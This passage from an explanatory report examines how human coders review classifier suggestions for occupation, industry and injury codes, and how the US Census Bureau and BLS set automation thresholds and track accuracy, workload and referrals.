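Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment by Beck and colleagues with expert coders and a shortlist, so we can only infer the effect of showing several candidates. A list should help most with oversights, such as settling too quickly on 4121 for the bookkeeper. It should help less when the coder doesn't know the rule that separates two codes, because both then look plausible. Expertise and a shortlist therefore probably work best together. However, each extra candidate also gives the coder another chance to replace a right code with a wrong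 one.

### People and classifiers struggle with the same answers

Reviewers may miss an error because the suggestion persuaded them, or because the case is so hard that they would have got it wrong anyway. He and Schonlau (2021), in *Coding Text Answers to Open-ended Questions*, show how common such hard cases may be. They used three surveys in which two people had coded every answer. The questions were about happiness, German democracy and a patient who can't get an appointment in time, and each had between 4 and 10 categories. He and Schonlau trained two types of classifier on part of each survey and tested them on the rest.

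The classifiers coded 58% to 79% of answers correctly and the people 82% to 97%, so the comparison had to allow for different error rates. He and Schonlau ranked the answers by the classifiers' estimated chance of error and split the ranking into about 30 groups. They calculated each coder's error rate in every group and correlated these rates. A correlation of 1 means that two coders' error rates rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The correlations were 0.31 to 0.89 between a classifier and a person, 0.29 to 0.65 between the two people, and at least 0.95 between the two classifiers.

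The study shows that the answers that were difficult for these classifiers were usually difficult for people too. It doesn't establish that people and algorithms make similar mistakes, as in its subtitle, because two coders can both fail on an answer and still choose different wrong codes. The correlations would also be lower for single answers, since averaging over groups removes much of the chance variation. The classifiers only counted words and short phrases, and different answers may be hard for a current language model.

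Shared difficulty limits what even an unbiased reviewer can catch. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, use a standard formula for the chance that a person and a machine are both wrong:

P(both wrong) = e_H·e_M + ρ·√(e_H(1 − e_H)·e_M(1 − e_M)),

where e_H and e_M are their error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors on single cases. Suppose both are wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in 1% of cases, so a person working alone would get 90% of the machine's errors right. If ρ is 0.5, both are wrong in 5.5% of cases, and the person would get only 45% of the machine's errors right.

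That 45% lies between the 34% and the 53% by which Swedish verifiers reduced errors. Some of the verifiers' apparent deference to the first coder may therefore have arisen because both found the same cases hard. In those cases, an office gains little by hiding the first code from the verifier.

Guo and colleagues also calculate how weak the correlation must be before software that combines two answers by their confidence can beat the better of the two. The limit was about 0.20 with 16 picture categories. Their formula would put it below 0.05 for the 436 groups of ISCO-08, but they tested nothing close to that many categories. The formula also doesn't cover a coder who thinks of a new answer after rereading the text.

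### When the classifier is better than the coder

In Zambia's labour force survey, enumerators interview people and assign the occupation and industry codes themselves. *Transforming Zambia's Labour Force Survey Using Artificial Intelligence* (Rossow, Edison and colleagues, 2025) compared the enumerators' codes with those of several language models for 1,000 people in the 2023 survey. A search program picked the 20 or so most relevant codes for each answer, and the model chose one, guided by 11 worked examples. Officials who oversee the survey had set the reference codes without using the enumerators' codes.

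The best model on occupations, GPT-4.1, matched 62.5% of the four-digit reference codes, while the enumerators matched 50.7%. On industries, the best model, GPT-5 mini, led by about 17 percentage points. The cheapest model cost $1.07 per 1,000 answers.

Enumerators are not expert coders, though. They have to find a code during the interview, often by keyword, in a codebook of more than 400 pages. The comparison also favours the models in one respect. Enumerators hear the whole answer but often write down only a few words, and the models received only those words. An enumerator who used an unwritten detail could choose the right code and still be marked wrong. Rossow and colleagues also found reference codes they thought were wrong, and vague answers that had been coded more or less arbitrarily. The exact gap is therefore uncertain, but at 12 to 17 points it is large enough that the models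 were probably better.

The study didn't have enumerators review the models' codes. Its published standard errors nevertheless reveal how much room a review would have had. Let b be the share of answers that only the model coded correctly and d the share that only the enumerator did. The standard error of the difference between them is

SE = √([b + d − (b − d)²] / n).

For GPT-4.1 and occupation, SE is 0.017, n is 1,000 and b − d is 0.118, so b + d is about 0.303. The 1,000 answers then divide as follows:

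| | Enumerator right | Enumerator wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 right | 415 | 210 |
| GPT-4.1 wrong | 92 | 283 |

If their errors were unrelated, both would have been wrong in about 185 cases instead of 283. The formula above gives a correlation of about 0.40 between their errors. The overlap that He and Schonlau found with simple classifiers therefore also exists with a modern language model.

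Someone who always knew whether to trust the model or the enumerator would reach 71.7% accuracy. If enumerators always insisted on their own code, accuracy would fall back to 50.7%. Only the model was right in 210 cases, and only the enumerator was right in 92. To improve on the model, enumerators would therefore have to override it at a rate at least 2.3 times as high in those 92 cases as in the 210.

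Experiments in other fields suggest that people who are weaker than the machine are bad at telling its mistakes from its right answers. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes two tasks from one study that used the same design and an AI with the same accuracy of 73%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's advice, which was still worse than the AI alone. In classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI's advice, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves.

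Their analysis of 106 experiments found the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, where g is the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual results), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the stronger of the two (g = −0.54), but better than people alone when people were stronger (g = 0.46). People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, as coders do with a shortlist.

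Newer evidence has not overturned this. The 2024 analysis found no clear loss or gain in its studies from 2022 and 2023, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out, a possible sign that the problem was fading. But *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI with 420 papers, nearly all new, and found a loss of 0.35 compared with the better of the person or the AI alone. AI agents did the searching and data extraction, and people made only small checks. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI on its own, and they varied enormously. The average is therefore a poor guide to any particular coding office, but it is a reason not to assume that adding a person improves a strong classifier.

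A better classifier may also make people less careful. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues found that people corrected an algorithm less when it was much more accurate than they were, which they call a dominance trap. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites an experiment in which recruiters read CVs less carefully, and judged them worse, when their AI was better. As a classifier improves, reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of its errors, while overriding it becomes more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

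The 2026 analysis found better results when people and AI divided the work. Its example divides the work by subtask, whereas a confidence threshold divides it by case. Either division should help because people decide only where they are likely to do better than the machine. Whether review helps depends on who is more accurate on the cases under review, which can differ from who is more accurate overall.

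### What might help

Coders could choose a code before they see the suggestion. The suggestion then can't influence their first choice, but it could still lead them to change it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics planned to test this but published no results. The pathology study doesn't show whether the approach works either, because its experts had made their own estimates weeks earlier.

An office could instead keep the classifier's code permanently hidden from the coder, have software compare the two codes, and send only disagreements to a second coder. This is independent verification with the classifier as one of the coders, so it saves the cost of a second person but none of the first person's time. It would also miss every case in which both chose the same wrong code, which could be up to 283 answers in the Zambian sample.

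Beck and colleagues suggest that one group could flag wrong suggestions and another could correct them, so that the first group can reject a suggestion without extra work. In their own experiment, however, people who only had to flag errors were no more accurate, because they also flagged more correct figures. The arrangement would raise accuracy only if the second group restored most of the correct answers that the first had flagged. It could do so if it coded the flagged answers from scratch, without knowing that anyone had rejected a code.

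**Explanations** are easy to add, but the evidence for them is mixed. The 2024 analysis found no clear effect of explanations or confidence scores. In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI that gave explanations, but those experiments may have differed in other ways.

An office can plant errors by slipping cases with known codes into a coder's work and attaching wrong suggestions to some of them. Statistics Sweden built a collection of cases with known codes for the 1970 census and found it most useful for training, in the two weeks before production began. Beck and colleagues propose spreading planted errors throughout a task. It is doubtful that this makes people more vigilant, since three wrong figures in a row at the start of their experiment had no lasting effect. But nobody told the participants what they had missed, and feedback might make planted errors more effective.

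Planted errors are more promising as a measurement. An office can estimate a coder's undercorrection to within about 10 percentage points by planting 100 errors, which takes 5,000 cases per coder at a rate of one error in every 50 cases. The errors have to resemble the classifier's real ones. A supervisor who planted only obvious errors might conclude that coders catch 82% of errors when they catch 31% of those that matter. Planting correct suggestions among the known cases measures overcorrection in the same way.

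In **blind double coding**, a second coder codes some of the answers again without seeing the suggestions or the first coder's choice. *On the Automatic Coding of Text Answers to Open-ended Questions in Surveys* proposes double coding the answers that a model predicts have a high risk of error. This helps because the answers that are hard for a model to code are often the ones people get wrong. But it misses mistakes in answers the model rates as low-risk, so an office that wants to know how its reviewers behave also needs to double code a random sample.

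If the classifier is wrong 10% of the time, a random sample of 1,000 reviewed cases contains about 100 wrong suggestions. Coding the sample again would take about 23 hours at the average speed of the French coders who worked without OPERAS, plus the time of a third coder to settle disagreements. The second coding can help separate errors caused by automation bias from errors on cases that are hard for any coder. Suppose reviewers accepted 50 of the 100 wrong suggestions, and the blind coders chose the same wrong code as the classifier in 30 of the 100 cases. The suggestions would account for only about 20 of the 50 errors. The other 30 would probably have happened anyway, and making reviewers more suspicious would do little to prevent them.

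## What if the text is too vague for any expert to code?

A classifier can have low confidence because it lacks knowledge that an expert has, or because the text lacks information that anyone would need to code it. *Occupation Coding During the Interview* (Schierholz, Gensicke and Tschersich, 2016) describes a German telephone survey in which a classifier found no code for 10% of 1,064 respondents, often because of a misspelt job title that a human coder would understand.

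Even an expert cannot tell which code fits the answer "nurse in a hospital". The German classification of occupations has 1,286 detailed codes and divides nursing by skill level. *Automating Survey Coding for Occupation* (Schierholz, 2014) lists 81301 for nursing assistants, 81302 for nurses and 81313 for specialist nurses, and a hospital may employ all three. Suppose a classifier gives these codes probabilities of 0.10, 0.70 and 0.20, and these are also their true shares among people who give this answer. A shortlist of all three always contains the right code, but the coder has no way to tell which one it is. The coder's best guess is 81302, which the classifier already ranked first and which is wrong 30% of the time. If a wrong code counts as a loss of 20 and reviewing a shortlist as a loss of 0.6, the shortlist raises the expected loss per answer from 6.0 to 6.6 without correcting any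 errors.

The score alone doesn't show whether the answer is too vague or the classifier lacks knowledge, but the training data might. If the data contain hundreds of nearly identical answers with several different codes, the answer is probably too vague. If they contain nothing similar, the classifier probably lacks knowledge. A language model can also make the distinction explicitly. In ONS Data Science Campus' *ClassifAI*, the model either picks an industry code or marks the answer as uncodable and writes a question that would clarify it.

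Coders differ in when they give up. In the German survey, one professional coder left 23 answers uncoded, 19 of them because several codes were possible. The other left only two uncoded. Student assistants later reviewed the disputed answers, and in 52 cases both assistants accepted the two coders' different codes. At least 7% of the 770 answers in that comparison therefore had more than one defensible code.

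### Making do with what is on file

Falling back to a broader code works here, because all three nursing codes start with 813, but it loses the skill level.

A "not specified" code also records that the answer was vague. Coders can easily confuse it with two other kinds of code. "Not elsewhere classified" is for specific jobs that have no category, and the German codes "without specialisation" are for jobs with mixed duties. Putting vague answers under either one inflates the counts of real occupations. Schierholz repeats the textbook advice to provide categories for uninformative answers, but an office can't easily add them to an official classification. It may have to keep extra codes of its own and decide later how to report them.

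Some offices use a rule to force a choice. One German coding manual tells coders to pick the least professionalised of the plausible categories, so they would code our nurse as an assistant. Coders who follow the rule will agree with each other, but Schierholz and colleagues warn that the rule makes the workforce look less professionalised than it is.

Other fields sometimes contain the missing fact. The UK classification has separate codes for primary and secondary teachers, so an employer name like "Hill Road Primary School" would probably determine the code for someone who wrote only "teacher". A hospital's name doesn't determine the nurse's code, because the codes differ by skill level. Asking what training the job requires would help much more.

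Collecting more text is less useful. Conrad and colleagues found that longer descriptions made coding slightly more reliable for difficult job titles but less reliable for easy ones, according to the review in *Occupation Coding During the Interview in a Web-First Sequential Mixed-Mode Survey* (Peycheva, Sakshaug and Calderwood, 2021).

### Showing the list to the person who has the job

The respondent knows the missing fact, so an office can show the respondent the shortlist during the interview. In the 2014 German survey, interviewers typed in the respondent's job and the classifier suggested up to five job titles, followed by "other occupation". Of the 1,064 respondents, 72.4% chose a title and 13.6% chose "other occupation". Most of the rest got no suggestions.

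The question took 37 seconds on average for the 72.4% of respondents who chose a title, 7 seconds less than the open question it could replace. But the 13.6% who chose "other occupation" would still need the open question. If they also spent 37 seconds on the list, the average loss over all respondents (0.136 × 37 = 5.0 seconds) would cancel out the average saving (0.724 × 7 = 5.1 seconds). The list would then save coding work in the office but almost no interview time. Schierholz and colleagues recommend showing it only when the classifier recognises the answer well. By their estimate, 61.3% would then choose a title and only 5.6% "other occupation".

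Respondents' choices matched one professional coder's five-digit codes in 61.8% of cases and the other's in 66.2%. On the same kind of answers, the coders matched each other in 65.8%. Among the 368 disputed answers, both student assistants judged the respondent's choice wrong in 23 cases, one coder's code wrong in 21, and the other's wrong in 42. Respondents therefore did about as well as professionals, at least when they found a title they liked.

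One man described himself as "vice director and teacher" and chose "Teacher - Elementary School". The recording confirms that he worked at an elementary school, but the interviewer hadn't written this down, so the coders didn't know it. Both coders applied rules he didn't know and classified him as a school manager, because vice principals are listed under that code in the official index and he oversaw 14 employees. The manager code wasn't on his list, so nobody knows whether he would have chosen it.

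Interviewers also influenced the choice. Across 209 recorded interviews, they left out at least one suggestion in 46% and read "other occupation" aloud in only 18%. In 4% they chose a title without reading any aloud. Many of the suggestions they skipped were absurd, so skipping them may have done little harm.

### Longer lists and broader categories

Later surveys used other kinds of list. Peycheva and colleagues studied Next Steps, a survey of young adults in England, when respondents were 25. Respondents or interviewers searched an index of over 27,000 job titles by typing keywords. The English experiment in *Evaluating a respondent-led look-up tool for occupation coding* used a similar tool.

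INSEE built a list of about 5,800 job titles that appear while the respondent types. Leroy, Malherbe and colleagues explain in *Machine learning for coding occupations in the Census* that the titles include the details the classification needs. A buyer, for example, has to choose between "buyer in industry" and "buyer in trade". Each title, together with the person's employment status, position and firm size, leads to exactly one code. People who find no suitable title write their own, and a coder handles it.

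In *Industry and occupation coding*, Domarchi, Maslovskaya and colleagues (2026) instead asked members of the NatCen panel, a random sample of people in the UK, to choose from a closed list of categories. The researchers compared these choices with office coding.

| Survey | List | Coded during the interview | Agreement with office coding (occupation) | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
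| German telephone survey | up to five suggestions | 72.4% | 61.8% and 66.2% (five digits) | 37 seconds |
| Next Steps, age 25 | search of job titles | 82.0% | – | 43 seconds |
| English look-up experiment | search of job titles | 86.8% | 64.7% (four digits) | – |
| French labour force survey | autocomplete | 80% | – | – |
| NatCen panel | closed list of categories | – | 55.8% (one digit) | shorter than open questions |

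The closed list had the lowest agreement, although it had the easiest test. Its agreement at the first digit was 55.8%, compared with 88% to 89% between the German respondents' choices and the coders' codes. For industry the figure was 61.7%, and at two digits agreement fell to 45.8%. The surveys differ in many ways, and the German figure leaves out people who found no suitable title. Still, a gap of more than 30 percentage points suggests that people recognise job titles much more easily than official categories. Domarchi and colleagues think the cheaper method could be useful where broad groups are enough, but only if the categories come closer to how people think about their jobs.

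*Dropout Rates and Response Times of an Occupation Search Tree* found that long lists at the last step of an occupation menu also made people abandon the question. Tijdens (2015), in *Self-identification of occupation in web surveys*, later tested a similar menu, with three levels and 1,603 occupations, and 67% of respondents ticked an occupation.

The French design also depends on how people answer. In the census, about 40% of the answers come on paper, and only 35% of those match a title on the list. If web respondents use the list as often as people in the labour force survey do (80%), it codes about 62% of all answers (0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 35%). INSEE's coders can handle at most another 12%, so a classifier has to code the remaining quarter or so without a respondent's help.

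### Do respondents take the first plausible entry?

ONS argues that it is hard for people to code their own answers accurately because the codes require specialist knowledge. In *Collecting Data*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention likewise recommend free text over drop-down lists. Someone who doesn't know the classification may pick the first title that sounds right and miss a better one.

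In the German survey, a person who sold trucks chose "salesman", which was true but led to the code for retail sales without product specialisation. The better title, "motor vehicle seller", wasn't among the options. In the recorded interviews, about 10% of respondents answered before the interviewer had finished reading the options. Schierholz and colleagues recommend rewriting the options so that each describes a single category precisely and nobody can pick a title that is true but vague.

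In Next Steps, 15% of the codes web respondents chose were for general or "not elsewhere classified" jobs, about the same as with interviewers. Peycheva and colleagues had expected a higher share on the web, where no interviewer could prompt respondents. The result is somewhat reassuring, but the study didn't check whether the codes were right, and a hasty respondent can also pick a specific code that is wrong.

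The English look-up experiment provides stronger evidence against self-coding. Although more than a third of the codes differed from the office's, 97.2% of respondents said their code described their job fairly or very well. The office's conventions could explain some of those differences, but not why people still in the same job got the same code only 60% of the time when they used the tool again. If each job has one right code, at most 60% + 40%/2 = 80% of the look-up codes can have been right.

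Office coding was more consistent over time, at 73.7%, so its limit is about 87%. The office coders nearly always agreed with each other, so most of the inconsistency over time probably came from people describing the same job differently, which better coders can't fix.

Respondents' doubts are still useful. *Navigating challenges in occupation data collection in a mixed-mode longitudinal survey* (2025) found that, in a later round of Next Steps, agreement with office coding depended on how well people thought the code described their job. It proposes sending missing and doubtful codes to office coders. This works like a confidence threshold, with the respondent supplying the score. But if nearly everyone is satisfied, as in the look-up experiment, such a threshold will miss most errors.

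### Asking a question instead of showing codes

A follow-up question gets the missing fact without requiring the respondent to know the classification. The German survey used a simple version, asking a second open question of the 4.3% of respondents whose job title was on a list of overly general ones, such as "clerk".

Language models can tailor a follow-up question to the respondent's answer. In *SOCbot* (2026), a model codes the job title during the interview and, if the title is too vague, asks about tasks, industry or qualifications. The nurse might only have to say whether she has specialist training. The classifier's shortlist is useful here after all, because the differences between its codes determine what to ask.

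*SOCbot* reports reliability comparable to trained coders' and finds the method feasible in large surveys. Agreement between coders varies widely, so "comparable" is a loose standard. The model can also code answers that a survey has already collected, so researchers could measure what the follow-up questions add by comparing its codes with and without them.

ONS's *Survey Assist* describes a similar tool designed for its online labour force survey. The prototype starts with industry codes, with occupation codes to follow. "Primary school" leads directly to a code, but "school" doesn't, so the model generates one open and one closed question for the respondent. ONS rejected look-up lists as unsuitable for such complex classifications. Respondents never see the code, so they can neither pick a wrong one nor correct the model's choice. ONS doesn't expect coders to routinely review the codes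 once the tool is in use. It planned to test the prototype on a few dozen people and then on thousands, checking its codes against those assigned by clerks.

Those checks need care, because a clerk who sees only the original answer doesn't have the information the follow-up question was meant to supply. Interviewing the same people twice would be a better test. If the follow-up questions recover missing information, people who haven't changed jobs should get the same code in both interviews more than 73.7% of the time, the rate office coders achieved from ordinary descriptions.

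## What happened when statistical agencies automated part of their coding?

Until 2012, clerks at the US Census Bureau's processing centre read every case in the American Community Survey and assigned it an industry code and an occupation code. *Creating an Automated Industry and Occupation Coding Process* (Thompson, Kornbau and Vesely, 2014) describes how the Bureau used a classifier to automate part of this work. The Bureau hoped to code both variables automatically for 55% of cases and make no more errors than its clerks, whose error rate had to stay at or below 5%.

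### The Census Bureau's first cut-off

The classifier learned from 1.5 million cases that clerks had coded in 2010. Its dictionary included a word or phrase if it appeared at least 30 times and clerks had given it the same code at least half the time. For complete answers, 15 appearances were enough. "Waiter in restaurant" appeared 45 times, and clerks had coded 35 of those people as waiters, so the dictionary included it. When an answer matched several entries, a logistic regression estimated how likely a clerk was to choose each candidate code. Staff then added fixed rules for common mistakes.

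The Bureau measured how often the classifier disagreed with clerks at different automation rates. These are the results for occupation, with a last column calculated from the other two:

| Occupations coded automatically | Disagreement among all automated cases | Disagreement among the last 10% of cases added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 4.5% | – |
| 40% | 5.3% | 8% |
| 50% | 8.4% | 21% |
| 60% | 13.4% | 39% |

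Raising automation from 40% to 50% increases the classifier's average disagreement with clerks by only three percentage points, but the two disagree on about a fifth of the newly automated cases.

When the classifier and a clerk disagree, the mistake may also be the clerk's. The Bureau therefore took 2,000 codes on which the two had disagreed, half for industry and half for occupation, and had its most experienced clerks code them again without time pressure. It ranked the cases from the highest classifier score to the lowest and kept a running total, which went up when the expert agreed with the classifier and down when the expert agreed with the original clerk. Experts mostly agreed with the classifier at high scores and with the clerk at lower ones. The Bureau set the cut-off roughly where the total fell below zero. Automating the cases above that point gave about the same overall accuracy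 as having clerks code everything.

For industry, this meant automating 56% of cases. For occupation, the total turned negative at about 40% but stayed close to zero until 43%, so the Bureau chose 43% and accepted a small loss of accuracy.

The data would be most accurate with a higher cutoff, at the score where the running total peaks and the classifier stops doing better than clerks. Every case automated below that score loses some of the accuracy gained above it. The Bureau in effect gave up that gain to automate more cases. That is reasonable for an office that mainly wants to save money, but one that mainly wants fewer errors should use the higher cutoff.

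The Bureau could have automated more of its coding. It had automated 55% for the 2000 census, but a later review found that the computer disagreed with clerks on about 10% of the industry codes and 13% of the occupation codes. Thompson and colleagues decided that automating more wasn't worth a similar loss of quality.

### Why one doubtful code sends both to a clerk

The classifier went into production in March 2012 and coded the expected shares of industries and occupations. But a person's industry and occupation codes both scored above the cut-offs in only about 30% of cases, and just one did in another 40%. According to Beckhusen and colleagues, both codes go to a clerk if either score is below its cut-off, so clerks still handled about 70% of cases.

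The Bureau's accounts don't explain this rule, but the way clerks work suggests a reason. As Thompson and colleagues note, clerks often use the industry answers to choose an occupation, and the occupation answers to choose an industry. To decide whether someone is a bookkeeper or an accounting clerk, a clerk would probably read the employer's name and business anyway, so assigning the industry code as well takes little extra time. The clerk can also make sure that the two codes are consistent.

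### The language model that took over in 2025

The Bureau built the replacement on Llama, an open language model from Meta. It reads all the answers together and predicts both codes at once, so an employer called "Hospital" makes healthcare occupations more likely. It can only choose from the official lists, so it cannot invent codes. The Bureau trained it on cases that clerks had coded in 2024, then added selected cases from 2023 and others that had caused problems.

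Bureau researchers had also tried semantic search, which finds the entry in the official index closest in meaning to the answer. *Improving the American Community Survey's Industry and Occupation Autocoding Process* (Zakrzeski, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 10,449 public cases with 271 possible industry codes and 570 possible occupation codes. It assigned the best code for both variables in 51% of cases, compared with 29% for the old system. Semantic search can handle new job titles without retraining, but it is weak on fine distinctions and can return plausible but wrong entries. The Bureau chose the trained model for production.

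Beckhusen and colleagues give the first three rows of this table, and the last two follow from them:

| Share of cases coded automatically | Old system | Language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Industry | 54% | 70% |
| Occupation | 43% | 68% |
| Both codes | 28% | 52% |
| Only one code above the threshold | 41% | 34% |
| Neither code above the threshold | 31% | 14% |

Clerks now get about 500,000 fewer cases a year, a 32% drop. This implies that their annual caseload fell from nearly 1.6 million to about 1.1 million.

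In about 71% of the remaining clerical cases (34 out of 48), the model is confident in one of the two codes, up from 57% under the old system. Improving its prediction of the other code in these cases would probably save more work than improving the model on answers where it is confident in neither.

Most of the increase in automation probably comes from the better model, though a looser error limit could explain a little of it. The clerks' limit was 5% when the old system began but is now 6%, and the Bureau chose the new threshold of 0.82 to match. For industry, the old system's disagreement was 4.5% at its cut-off and 5.4% at an automation rate of 60%, so a 6% limit might have added several percentage points to the automation rate, which actually rose by 16 points. For occupation, the disagreement was already 5.9%, so a looser limit explains almost none of the 25-point rise.

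The new system takes about six hours to run, compared with 20 minutes for the old one, and needs cloud computing. The extra time and computing are worthwhile because clerks have half a million fewer cases to handle. Beckhusen and colleagues still see a use for the old system and point out that fixed rules are cheaper and easier to maintain for some coding tasks.

### Fewer cases, but harder ones

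Clerks' working hours may fall by less than the 32% drop in cases, because the language model may have taken over the quicker cases. Suppose those cases needed half as much of a clerk's time as the ones that remain. Per 100 people in the survey, clerks used to spend 24 × 0.5 + 48 × 1 = 60 units of time and now spend 48, a saving of 20%. The average time per clerical case rises by 20%, so a supervisor who looked only at cases per hour might wrongly conclude that the clerks had become slower.

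The Bureau is also watching for a rise in the referral rate, and Beckhusen and colleagues ask whether this could cancel out the savings. A referral is probably a case that a clerk can't settle and passes to a more experienced colleague.

The referral rate should rise even if the number of referrals doesn't. In an invented example, clerks refer 10% of 72 cases, or 7.2. If the language model takes over 24 cases that nobody would have referred, the same 7.2 referrals are 15% of the remaining 48. If each referral adds as much work as five ordinary cases, the total work falls from 72 + 36 = 108 to 48 + 36 = 84, a saving of 22%, compared with 33% if referrals are ignored. The saving would disappear only if clerks referred 12 of the 48 cases, or 25%. The Bureau therefore needs to track the number of referrals as well as the rate, and find out which codes cause most of them.

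Harder cases also complicate the comparison of error rates. The model's error rate matches the clerks' limit, but the model codes only the answers that are easiest for it to classify. Suppose clerks miscode 3% of the easier half of the answers and 9% of the harder half, for an average of 6%. If a model with a 6% error rate takes over the easier half, errors there double and the overall error rate rises to 7.5%. The clerks' rate rises to 9%, above their limit, although their coding is no worse. The expert recoding in 2012 could detect such a loss because it compared the classifier and the clerks on the same cases.

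Thompson and colleagues suggested using the classifier's low-confidence codes to sort the cases left to clerks, so that a clerk would see similar cases together. The clerk could then concentrate on the details that separate two codes, and might work faster. Sorting, unlike a shortlist, doesn't require showing the clerk any suggested code.

Clerks also check the classifier. When the 2012 system went into use, the Bureau began drawing a monthly sample of automated codes for clerks to code again. The samples covered all industries and occupations but focused on codes with high disagreement. If a code kept doing worse than expected, staff looked for wrong or missing dictionary entries. Such a sample is good for finding faults, but its raw disagreement rate would overstate the average for all automated codes.

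### Injury reports: a classifier that beat the manual process

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) also wanted to save work, and its coding was inconsistent. In its Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses, employers describe hundreds of thousands of cases a year in a few words each. BLS codes each case for the worker's occupation, the nature of the injury, the part of the body, the event, the source (the object or substance that caused the harm) and sometimes a secondary source. When two experts coded the same descriptions, they agreed only about 70% of the time.

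In 2014, Measure, in *Automated Coding of Worker Injury Narratives*, found that two kinds of classifier were about as accurate as trained coders or better. Measure, in *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, later gave these figures for 1,000 cases:

| Code | Manual process | Classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Occupation | 68.3% | 74.3% |
| Nature of injury | 82.0% | 88.2% |
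| Part of body | 84.6% | 87.4% |
| Event | 52.2% | 61.7% |
| Source | 62.7% | 65.8% |

The manual process included regional and national reviewers and automated checks, yet the classifier was more accurate on all five codes. *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding* (Measure, 2017) then reported that a neural network coded 78.6% of occupations correctly and made an estimated 39% fewer errors overall than the manual process.

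This evidence is stronger than a comparison with clerks' codes. Three experts from different regions coded each case without seeing the original codes or talking to each other, and national experts settled any disagreements. The experts often disagreed, so many of the reference codes are still uncertain. But that uncertainty lowers the measured accuracy of both the classifier and the manual process, so it can't easily explain why the classifier scored higher on every code.

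BLS also set its threshold differently. For each possible threshold, Measure combined the classifier's codes above it with the human codes below it and compared the result with the experts' codes. He was looking for the point of best overall quality, which the Census Bureau went past. Because the classifier was better than the manual process on average, BLS could automate a large share of its codes without losing accuracy.

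The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* (2025) shows how far this went:

| Survey year | Occupation | Nature | Part of body | Source | Event |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2016 | 75% | 70% | 68% | 25% | 14% |
| 2019 | 90% | 94% | 91% | 71% | 73% |
| 2020 | 65% | 73% | 70% | 50% | 66% |
| 2021 | 81% | 95% | 91% | 94% | 95% |
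| 2022 | 83% | 95% | 95% | 92% | 93% |
| 2023 | 89% | 72% | 82% | 84% | 81% |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) instructs staff to review and validate every automatically assigned code in its injury survey, and staff still assign many codes themselves, according to *Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, part of the BLS handbook of methods. The review is close to dependent verification, with a classifier as the first coder. BLS doesn't appear to publish how often reviewers change a code or how often those changes are correct, so it is hard to tell whether the review improves on a classifier that already outperformed the manual process.

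Staff have also moved to other work. In Nextgov's *How the Bureau of Labor Statistics is Ditching Hand-coding Data* (2019), Measure said staff had more time to contact companies whose answers they needed and to review the coded results. This could improve the survey in ways that coding accuracy doesn't reflect, but Measure gave no estimate of how many hours staff gained.

### Why automation fell in 2020 and again in 2023

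BLS publishes the 2020 fall without explaining it, but the most likely cause is COVID-19. According to BLS's *How COVID-19 is reflected in the SOII data*, the injury classification had no code for the disease, so coders put it under "other diseases due to viruses, not elsewhere classified". In 2020 this category had an estimated 390,020 of the 1,176,340 private-sector cases with days away from work, or about 33%. The last published estimate before that was 20 cases, in 2015, so a classifier that learns from past cases would have seen almost none like these.

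The surge in COVID-19 cases was large enough to explain the whole fall in the share of codes assigned automatically. If staff had coded every COVID-19 case by hand and automation had stayed at its 2019 level for the rest, the automated share of occupation codes would have dropped from 90% to about 60%, but it only dropped to 65%. The actual share was also higher than this calculation gives for each of the other codes. The estimate is rough because the COVID-19 figures are national estimates for private industry, not counts of the cases BLS coded.

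It is less obvious why automatic coding of occupations fell, since catching COVID-19 doesn't change a worker's occupation. BLS may have sent whole cases to staff when the illness was unfamiliar. In 2019, Measure had advised moving slowly and keeping people involved in case something unexpected happened. The classifier could also be responsible. The neural network in Measure's 2017 paper uses both the job title and the incident description to choose an occupation, so an unfamiliar description could lower its confidence even when the job is familiar.

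Other explanations fit less well. BLS adopted a new occupation classification in 2019, but automation of occupation codes reached 90% that year. BLS's *Effects of COVID-19 Pandemic on Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* reports that the pandemic also affected the availability of data collection staff, but a staff shortage would be a reason to automate more.

Automation recovered in 2021. By then BLS had a year of coded COVID-19 cases to learn from, and according to Oh, it also switched to a newer type of language model that year. It is hard to tell which change helped more.

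The cause of the 2023 fall is clearer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics introduced a thoroughly revised injury classification that year, and the automated share fell for all the injury codes, most sharply for nature codes, from 95% to 72%. The automated share of occupation codes, which have a separate classification, rose from 83% to 89%. Measure had warned in 2017 that a new classification might force a return to manual coding until the bureau had enough new examples.

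A drop in automation can therefore multiply the work left to staff when most coding is automated. When the share of nature codes assigned automatically fell from 95% to 72%, the share left to staff rose more than fivefold, from 5% to 28%. An office that has cut its coding staff to suit a year of high automation may not have enough people when the classification changes or a new disease appears.

### Spending diaries, working conditions and shared coding services

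Respondents to the US Consumer Expenditure Diary write down what they buy, producing about 30,000 records a month. According to *Automated Coding Approaches Using Machine Learning* (2025), coding these records used to involve two agencies, two sets of item codes and several layers of manual review. A system launched in 2024 significantly reduced time and costs, but the paper's summary gives no figures. Some of the saving may come from a simpler process rather than the classifier.

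In *Autocoding open ended text into item codes in the CE Diary Survey*, Pollock explains that a dictionary codes about half of the records directly. For the rest, a classifier made of many decision trees predicts a code, and people review its low-confidence predictions. The system also compares the diary text with the official description of the predicted item, and handles entries that combine purchases, such as "shirts and pants", in a separate step.

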